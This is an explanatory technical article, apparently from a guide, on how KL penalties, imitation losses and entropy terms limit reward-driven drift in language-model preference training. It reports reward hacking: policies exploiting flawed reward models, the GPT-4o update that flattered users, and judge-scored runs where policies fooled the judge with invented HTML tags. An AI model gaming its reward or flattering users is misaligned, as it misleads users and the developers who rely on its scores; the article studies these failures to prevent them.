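# Regularisers that limit reward-driven drift when language models are fine-tuned on preferences

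## What drifts during preference training, and what a regulariser does

Preference training adjusts a language model towards answers that people prefer. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Preference training uses a score that only estimates what people want, so when it pushes hard towards a high score, the model can start to give bad answers that score well. The model can also lose skills it had before, or give nearly the same answer every time. To limit these changes, developers add a term called a regulariser to the training objective.

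### From pretrained model to policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying those probabilities along a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over responses, and the user receives one sample from it. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does, the distribution that training adjusts is called a policy.

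The best-known pipeline produced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three steps, which started from the pretrained model GPT-3. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and training raised the probability that the model gave to those answers. A frozen copy of the model at this point commonly serves as the reference model, against which developers measure later change.

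In the second step, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

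$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a labeller prefers $y_1$. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training fits the scores by minimising the negative log-probability of the labellers' actual choices, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

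The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result. Ouyang's team set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers scored 0 on average.

Such a reward model contains errors from the start. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of labellers and tested them on a held-out group, the models predicted that group's choices with 69.6% accuracy.

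The third step is policy optimisation. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of responses that scored above some baseline $b(x)$ and lowers the rest. For each sampled response the update follows

$$\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The common algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which InstructGPT used, trains a second network to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead draws several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. Both also clip the ratio between a response's new probability and its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one update, but not how far it moves over thousands of updates. The objective in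 *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore has both a clipped reward term and a separate penalty for distance from the reference model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model or sampling. It increases the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring each against its probability under the reference model. A coefficient in the loss acts as a penalty for moving away from the reference model, although the loss has no separate penalty term.

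Training on verifiable rewards keeps the sampling and updates but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem matches the known one. Some recent recipes of this type omit the penalty for drifting from the reference model because it slows training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that doing so is risky when the score comes from a reward model or from another language model acting as judge.

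### Overoptimisation, forgetting and diversity collapse

Training maximises a proxy reward, a score that should track the true reward, which is the quality we actually want. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Huang and colleagues describe a run in which the reward model overrated responses that contained apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, which earned inflated scores, until the run collapsed.

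The same problem has occurred in deployed products. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users had both looked good before launch, so they missed the problem much as the reward had.

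A reward error can also spread beyond the prompts on which the reward applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces increasing mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a selectable "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that reward scored answers containing the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward had never applied, as in samples with it. More harmful habits could spread in the same way.

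Forgetting is a different kind of damage that appears on tasks the reward does not cover. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on about 44,000 preference pairs about helpfulness. After training, the model gave the preferred response the higher probability on 65.4% of held-out pairs, up from 61.6%. But its score fell from 84.9 to 76.3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 80.6 to 70.7 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Its average score across five benchmarks fell by 5.35 points.

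DPO's built-in pull towards the reference model did not prevent this, although it was active throughout at a usual setting. Training on a random twentieth of the pairs lowered benchmark scores by 2.09 points and raised preference accuracy by 3.16 points, compared with 3.76 for the full set. In this experiment, the remaining pairs mainly lowered benchmark scores further.

A model's outputs can become less diverse even when its accuracy holds and the reward is correct. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which had no penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the line of models that answers without writing out its reasoning first, that last stage alone removed 37% of the pretrained model's diversity of meaning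 on GSM8K. The reward was correct, but training on it concentrated probability on the dominant way to reach a right answer. Not all narrowing is reward-driven. In the line that reasons before answering, most of the loss happened during SFT, before any reward was used, so no regulariser on the later stages could have prevented it.

A remedy for one of these problems may do little for another. After training with PPO, the InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues first tried a stronger penalty for leaving the reference model. This cut the reward considerably, and the two reading scores never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. They then added an imitation loss, which trains the policy to give high probability to ordinary pretraining text, and found a setting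 that reversed both drops while lowering the reward only slightly. The final models still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

The likely explanation is that the penalty compared the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining text spanned the full range of GPT-3's training data.

Narrow habits and lost ability can respond to different treatments, as an experiment on values shows. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used multiple-choice questions to train models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The trained side came to dominate the models' ordinary answers. The models also became worse at arguing the other side on request, mostly when they failed to recognise which answer belonged to that side. Weaker regularisation made this loss of ability worse in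 both reinforcement learning and DPO. Further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability but left the one-sided default mostly in place. The training signal was one-sided by design, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about commercial models.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Regularisers are built from a few quantities that describe how spread out a distribution is and how far it lies from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes:

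$$H(P) = -\sum_i P_i \ln P_i \qquad \text{(entropy)}$$

$$H(P,Q) = -\sum_i P_i \ln Q_i \qquad \text{(cross-entropy)}$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i} = H(P,Q) - H(P) \qquad \text{(KL divergence)}$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that $Q$ gives to outcomes drawn from $P$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of the cross-entropy that comes from the mismatch between $P$ and $Q$, and it is zero only when they are identical. All three are measured in nats when natural logarithms are used.

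Suppose a model can answer a question only with yes or no. The reference model assigns each answer a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy assigns 0.9 to yes and 0.1 to no.

$$H(\pi) = -(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.325$$

$$H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -(0.9 \ln 0.5 + 0.1 \ln 0.5) = 0.693$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$$

The order of the two distributions changes the KL divergence. With the reference first, the same pair gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = 0.511$. The usual KL penalty, called reverse KL, puts the policy first. It is an average over the policy's own responses. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers can therefore estimate it from the samples that training already draws, by subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the policy's. Forward KL puts the target distribution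 first. An imitation loss is the policy's cross-entropy on trusted text, which equals forward KL plus the entropy of the text, a constant that training cannot change.

If the policy stops answering "no" altogether, reverse KL rises only to 0.693, but forward KL becomes infinite. A reverse KL penalty therefore adds only a finite amount to the loss when the policy drops a response, whereas an imitation loss on text containing that response grows without limit as the response's probability approaches zero.

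Entropy does not depend on which answers a model gives high probability. If a policy moved from 0.9 yes and 0.1 no to 0.1 yes and 0.9 no, its entropy would stay at 0.325, but its KL divergence from the original policy would be 1.76.

### The objective

Most of the methods in use are special cases of one objective, which training maximises on average over prompts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;-\; \gamma\,L_{\text{imit}}(\pi) \;+\; \alpha\,H(\pi)$$

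The objective is the proxy reward minus weighted penalties. The entropy bonus has a plus sign because it rewards spread, which amounts to penalising concentration. $L_{\text{imit}}$ is the imitation loss, usually computed on separate text with its own prompts. Setting a coefficient to zero removes its term. InstructGPT's final recipe used $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and many pipelines use $\beta$ alone. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular regulariser in 2026 and notes that many others appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next.

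Each coefficient sets how much reward offsets one unit of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, one nat of divergence cancels a tenth of a point of reward. The value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward, since doubling every score while keeping $\beta$ fixed halves the penalty's weight relative to the reward. Notation also varies: Dierking and colleagues multiply the KL term by $\beta^{-1}$, so a larger $\beta$ in their results means a weaker penalty.

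### An example with four responses

Suppose that one prompt has only four possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.01 | 2 | −1 |

The reward model correctly scores A and B as good answers and C as a poor one, but it gives its highest score to D, the worst response. The reference model's expected proxy reward is $0.50 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.82$, and its expected true reward is $0.50 + 0.30 + 0 - 0.01 = 0.79$. The two are close because the reference model almost never produces D.

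A developer could easily miss the mistake for the same reason. Only about 2% of the preference pairs sampled from the reference model contain D, so a reward model that ranks every other pair correctly would look excellent on a held-out test. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three outputs, where the worst output has a probability of 0.02 and the highest score. The reward in that example also correlates with true quality as long as the outputs come from the original model.

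Without a regulariser, training can only end with the policy giving D a probability of 1, because no other policy reaches the highest possible expected proxy reward of 2. The average score is initially 0.82, so A and B score 0.18 above average, C scores 0.82 below and D scores 1.18 above. At first D has little effect, since only about 8% of eight-sample groups contain it, and most of the change is a welcome shift from C to A and B. But each appearance of D raises its probability, so it appears more often. Once the policy stops producing C, the average score is 1 plus the probability of D. A and B, which each score 1, are now below average, so the updates make them less likely although nothing is wrong with them.

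Two policies from along the way, which roughly preserve the original ratio of A to B, show how the measurements move:

| Policy (A, B, C, D) | Proxy reward | True reward | Entropy | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.50, 0.30, 0.19, 0.01) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Early (0.56, 0.33, 0.08, 0.03) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Late (0.31, 0.19, 0.00, 0.50) | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.03 | 1.72 |
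| End (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 4.61 |

The early policy beats the reference model on both the proxy and the true reward, so some movement away from the reference is useful. By the late policy, the proxy reward has nearly doubled and the true reward has fallen to zero. A developer tracking the KL divergence would have had warning of this, but one tracking only entropy would not, because entropy has barely changed.

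D could do harm even without the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which classifies reward errors, distinguishes a bad output that outscores the best one, as D does here, from a bad output with a middling score. If the reward model had given D 0.9, above the reference model's average but below A and B, training would no longer end at D. It could still stall near D on the way, though, and improve the true reward more slowly.

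The example has only one prompt, so it cannot show forgetting, which is the effect of the same updates on the model's answers to other prompts. It can show diversity collapse, even without any error in the reward. If D's proxy reward is changed to −1, its true value, every mixture of A and B becomes optimal. The reward does not keep their probabilities at 0.50 and 0.30, so the policy may settle on one of them. If the reward model then scored B at 0.99 instead of 1, the only optimal policy would be to answer A every time.

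## Set the KL penalty to the reference model

The KL penalty is the default regulariser in preference training, and developers usually add imitation losses and entropy bonuses to it. The reference model is usually the one that preference training starts from, but Lambert's *Regularization* notes that an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint can also be used.

Lambert's *Lecture 10* traces the KL penalty to 2017 work by Jaques and colleagues on fine-tuning models that generate sequences. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used it in the first training of a language model on human preferences, with a controller that adjusted the coefficient $\beta$ during the run. Later recipes mostly used a small fixed $\beta$, and many recent ones omit the penalty.

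### The policy that the penalty aims at

For a single prompt, the objective with only the KL term is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The best policy has a closed form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. The probabilities must sum to 1, so add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

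$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ and collecting everything that does not depend on $y$ into one constant gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by the normalising constant $Z$. Writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ gives $J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence to $\pi^*$.

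A very large $\beta$ keeps the fine-tuned model close to the reference model, and a $\beta$ near zero puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring response. A response that the reference model never produces stays at zero probability whatever its reward. The formula gives the objective's optimum, which a training run may not reach. It assumes that training can set each prompt's distribution freely, but a network shares its weights across prompts and training usually stops early.

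For the four-response example, in which the reward model gives its highest score to the worst response, D, the optimum is as follows.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | D | Proxy reward | True reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
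| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.65 | −0.30 | 2.42 |

The true reward peaks at a $\beta$ of about 0.92. Below about 0.47, the trained policy is worse than the model it started from. The proxy reward rises down the table, so a developer who looked only at that column would choose the last row. The safe range also depends on the size of the reward error, which the developer doesn't know. If the reward model had scored D at 3 instead of 2, the true reward at $\beta = 1$ would be 0.77, already below the reference model's.

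The penalty preserves diversity better when the reward is correct. If the reward model gave D its correct score of −1, the penalised optimum would keep A and B at their original ratio of five to three, because equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. If it scored B at 0.99 instead of 1, the ratio would shift by only 1% at $\beta = 1$, whereas the unpenalised optimum would drop B altogether.

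### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. $\pi^*$ has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. In some cases the match is exact, such as when the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta = 1$. The optimum is then the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Sampling from the reference model and keeping each text with the probability that it is inoffensive would give the same distribution.

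The match also holds for a Bradley-Terry reward model, since $e^{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}$ is the odds that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. In the example, the odds of D over A start at 1 to 50. D scores 1 higher, which means a 73% chance that a labeller prefers it, or odds of 2.7 to 1. At $\beta = 1$ the new odds are 2.7 to 50. A $\beta$ of 0.2 raises the preference odds to the fifth power, 148 to 1, as though five independent labellers had each given the same evidence, and D becomes about three times as likely as A.

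On this reading, choosing a small $\beta$ means treating the reward model's scores as far more certain than they are. The open-instruct training library fixes $\beta$ at 0.05 in the code that Lambert cites, so a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 485 million. Training normally stops long before a policy gets that far, so the number of updates probably limits drift in such runs as much as the penalty does.

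Researchers disagree about how far the Bayesian reading justifies the KL penalty. Its defenders argue that the penalty does more than stabilise training. They say that without it, even a perfect reward would push the model towards a single best response, while a language model is supposed to represent a whole distribution. They also like that the Bayesian reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it, since filtering samples at generation time can approximate the same target as training.

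Sceptics answer that a system meant to choose the best action should choose it every time. If users want ten different drafts, they argue, the reward should favour variety directly, because closeness to web text is an odd substitute for it. On this view, the penalty mainly slows changes to the policy while the reward is unreliable.

The two sides disagree mostly about what to do when the reward is accurate. When it is inaccurate, the Bayesian form does not in itself offer any protection. The policy that gives D a 65% chance is a correctly computed posterior, but the reward it uses as evidence is wrong.

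### One coefficient for closeness and spread

The KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, so the penalised objective can be rearranged as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] + \beta H(\pi)$$

The first part rewards the policy for responses that have high probability under the reference model, and the second is an entropy bonus. Both have the coefficient $\beta$.

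With only the cross-entropy half of the penalty at $\beta = 1$, A scores $1 + \ln 0.5 = 0.31$, B −0.20, C −1.66 and D −2.61, so the optimal policy always answers A. This is the reference model's most likely response, but the policy loses all variety. With only the entropy half at the same strength, the optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r}$ and gives D a probability of 0.53, even though D was rare under the reference model, because the objective no longer includes the reference probabilities.

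Lowering $\beta$ weakens both the cross-entropy and entropy terms, but their measured values need not change by similar amounts. Between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ in the example, cross-entropy rises from 1.06 to 3.30 while entropy falls only from 1.00 to 0.88. A developer who wants more varied outputs without keeping the model closer to the reference, or the reverse, needs a separate weight for each term.

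### Estimating the penalty from samples

The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute, so training code estimates it from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities at each sampled token. Implementers also choose which formula to apply to that difference and whether to put the result in the reward or in the loss.

Let $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ be the ratio of the two probabilities for a sampled token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) sets out the common estimators, which come from a 2020 note by John Schulman:

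$$k_1 = -\ln\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\ln\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln\rho$$

InstructGPT used $k_1$, and DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used $k_3$. On average, $k_1$ and $k_3$ equal the true divergence, but $k_2$ does not. Unlike $k_1$, $k_3$ is never negative for a single sample.

$k_3$ is attractive because it is less noisy than $k_1$ near the reference model. For example, if the reference gives each answer to a yes/no question a probability of 0.5 and the policy has moved to 0.55 for yes, the true divergence is 0.005. A sample of $k_1$ is either 0.095 or −0.105, while a sample of $k_3$ is 0.004 or 0.006. This advantage is gone by the time the policy says yes 90% of the time, as the first columns below show.

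An unbiased estimator of the KL divergence can still move the policy in the wrong direction, because training uses the estimator's gradient. When the penalty is part of the reward, the code treats it as a fixed number, and the update makes heavily penalised tokens less likely. When the penalty is part of the loss, the code differentiates the estimator's formula. For the policy that answers yes with probability 0.9, the true divergence is 0.368 and its gradient with respect to the log-odds of yes is 0.198. A positive gradient moves the policy back towards the reference.

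| Estimator | Value on "yes" | Value on "no" | Average | Gradient, in reward | Gradient, in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.285 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| $k_3$ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.368 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

Only two of the six entries are correct. In the loss, $k_1$ has no effect on average. In the reward, $k_3$ has the wrong sign. It penalises "no" much more than "yes", although the policy already produces "no" too rarely, so the update makes "no" even rarer. By contrast, $k_1$ in the reward gives "no" a negative penalty, which raises its reward.

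Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ each in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with a verifiable reward, using KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1. With $k_1$ in the loss, several runs became unstable, which they attribute to a term that adds noise without pulling the model towards the reference. With $k_3$ in the reward, every run collapsed partly or completely. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss.

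They were surprised that training with $k_3$ in the loss was stable, because its gradient is also biased. They explain that this gradient equals that of the forward KL divergence at each token, so it points in a sensible direction but has the wrong size for the stated objective (0.400 instead of 0.198 in the small case above). Models trained with $k_1$ in the reward still did better. At a coefficient of 0.05, their average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. The reward was always a correctness check, so the experiment shows which implementation trains well, but not which one best limits exploitation of a flawed reward model.

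In large training systems, the copy of the model that generates responses often lags behind the copy that learns. Shah and colleagues tested lags of 5, 10 and 20 on a number puzzle. They found that the two stable placements of the penalty, even with a coefficient of 0.005, prevented instabilities that appeared without any penalty. None of the four placements has an exactly correct gradient under such a lag.

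*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model, corrects $k_3$ in the loss by multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the response was generated. If the policy hasn't changed since then, this ratio equals 1, but its gradient isn't zero, and it supplies the part of the gradient that is missing when $k_3$ is used alone in the loss. In the table, $k_3$'s two entries add up to $-0.202 + 0.400 = 0.198$. Without the correction, when a sampled token had become much less likely under the policy than under the reference, the gradient gave that token a huge weight, and the resulting noise degraded later samples.

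The exponential in $k_3$ also makes it unsuitable for scoring whole responses at once. If a 1,000-token response is on average 0.01 nats per token more likely under the reference, $k_1$ is −10 and $k_2$ is 50, but $k_3$ is about 22,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses $k_2$ in the loss for this reason, in models that do not generate text strictly from left to right. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reduces the dependence on samples by computing the divergence exactly over the $k$ most likely next tokens and sampling only for the rest.

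### Recipes that drop the penalty

Many recent recipes set $\beta$ to zero, nearly all of them for training on verifiable rewards. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained this way. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. Ackermann and colleagues, however, cite a 2025 Kimi recipe that kept the penalty for stability.

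The usual reasoning is that a correctness check is harder to exploit than a reward model, so penalising distance from the reference limits learning and gives little protection. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines rule-based rewards for reasoning with a generative reward model for general tasks, and varies the penalty by domain. It reports that a weak penalty or none could improve performance in mathematics.

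In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with automatic tests as the reward. Lambert, a co-author, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe omits it. The instabilities did not appear in tasks where the model took fewer than five turns, and they grew worse beyond ten.

The main threat in these long tasks was a mismatch between the model that generated the text and the model being trained, which the KL penalty does not directly address. Ivison and colleagues instead exclude tokens from the update when the two models' probabilities for them differ too much. This masking limits the harm from stale or mismatched samples, but it does not limit how far the policy can eventually drift from the reference model, so it cannot replace the KL penalty where the concern is an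 exploitable reward.

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with and without the penalty under three kinds of reward. When the reward came from a reward model, they measured how often a GPT-4.1-Nano judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. For the other two rewards, they measured accuracy on GSM8K.

| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
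| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Rule-based check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The KL penalty helped with both learned rewards, but with the rule-based reward it either hurt or made no difference. The collapse to 1.9% came with a judge that had been given the correct answer. In judge-scored runs without regularisation, policies learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The models are small, and in the first two rows GPT-4.1-Nano supplied both the preferences and the final verdicts, but the pattern fits the theory. A different regulariser, which penalises the size of the reward's gradient, beat the KL penalty in all six rows, so the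 table is stronger evidence for regularising learned rewards than for using the KL penalty to do it.

A reward that checks answers correctly also does not preserve variety in a model's outputs. Olmo 3's outputs, for example, became less varied in its final training stage. Developers who drop the KL penalty because the reward is hard to exploit still need to decide whether losing variety matters for their use.

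### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some reward errors, no KL penalty is strong enough. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the error takes extreme values. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. Incomes and stock returns are examples. Heights, which roughly follow a bell curve, have a light tail.

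Their central theorem states that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, then some policy has an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a policy can shift probability $10/t$ onto responses that score above a very high threshold $t$, so that those responses alone contribute at least 10 to the average reward.

The table gives the penalty for two reference models. One has a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and the other has a light tail, where it is $e^{-t}$. The last column uses the Rényi divergence instead of KL.

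| Score threshold $t$ | Probability moved | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Rényi (order 2), heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 | 16.1 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain in reward with less and less divergence by using rarer and more extreme exploits. The sum $Z$ in the formula for $\pi^*$ is then infinite, so the penalised objective has no maximum at any $\beta$. The policy behaves like the reference model 99.99% of the time, and its true reward hardly changes. The "catastrophic" outcome in the theorem is an enormous score with no improvement. The theorem doesn't by itself imply that answers get worse.

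Among other assumptions, the argument requires rewards to follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. They cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, because a model with a finite maximum length has finitely many responses and so its reward is bounded. The theorem also shows only that such low-divergence policies exist. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that ordinary training with a fixed $\beta$ would increase both reward and divergence than that it would find one of them. They are more worried about runs that hold the divergence at a cap. Once a run reaches the cap, more extreme exploits can raise the score without increasing the divergence, and this may raise the score more than keeping ordinary answers good.

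They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly found light ones. Scores for 16,000 responses generated by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Random strings of tokens gave an ambiguous result for one of the two reward models. The team also searched for token sequences with high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in reward, while its KL divergence from the reference model would be 13.35 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the models date from 2023, so these results are reassuring only about exploits that are easy to find.

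Light-tailed errors alone do not make it safe to weaken the penalty, though. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening it raises true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and if true quality has no upper bound. Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors, averaging zero, on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and selecting more strongly for score brings true quality back to average. The four-response example fails for a related reason: the largest error falls on the worst response, so D still takes over at $\beta = 0.2$ even though no reward exceeds 2.

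The simplest reply to the heavy-tail argument is to bound the reward. Verifiable rewards are usually 0 or 1 already, and a developer can clip a reward model's score. If scores span a range $R$, the optimal policy can multiply any response's reference probability by at most $e^{R/\beta}$, so a sufficiently large $\beta$ keeps rare exploits rare. However, clipping discards useful information when extreme scores reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would lose any incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

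Changing the divergence is another option. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a ratio of a billion on one response in ten thousand adds little to it. The Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio, so such a response dominates it. In the table, the Rényi divergence rises as the exploit becomes rarer. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed bound on the Rényi divergence limits how far the proxy reward can rise for a family of tails that includes some heavy ones, but not power laws such as the $t^{-3}$ tail in the table.

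They tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a learned reward and a stronger reward model as the gold standard. Since ordinary reward models appear to have light tails, they made the training reward heavy-tailed by raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. Higher-order Rényi penalties kept the training reward and the gold score more closely aligned. But all runs used the same coefficient, and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL at these orders, so part of the improvement may come from a heavier penalty.

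The theoretical guarantees of a KL penalty are not yet settled here. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves that KL-regularised learning can tolerate limited error in the reward estimate when noise is light-tailed, but leaves heavy-tailed errors as an open problem.

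## Add an imitation loss during reinforcement learning

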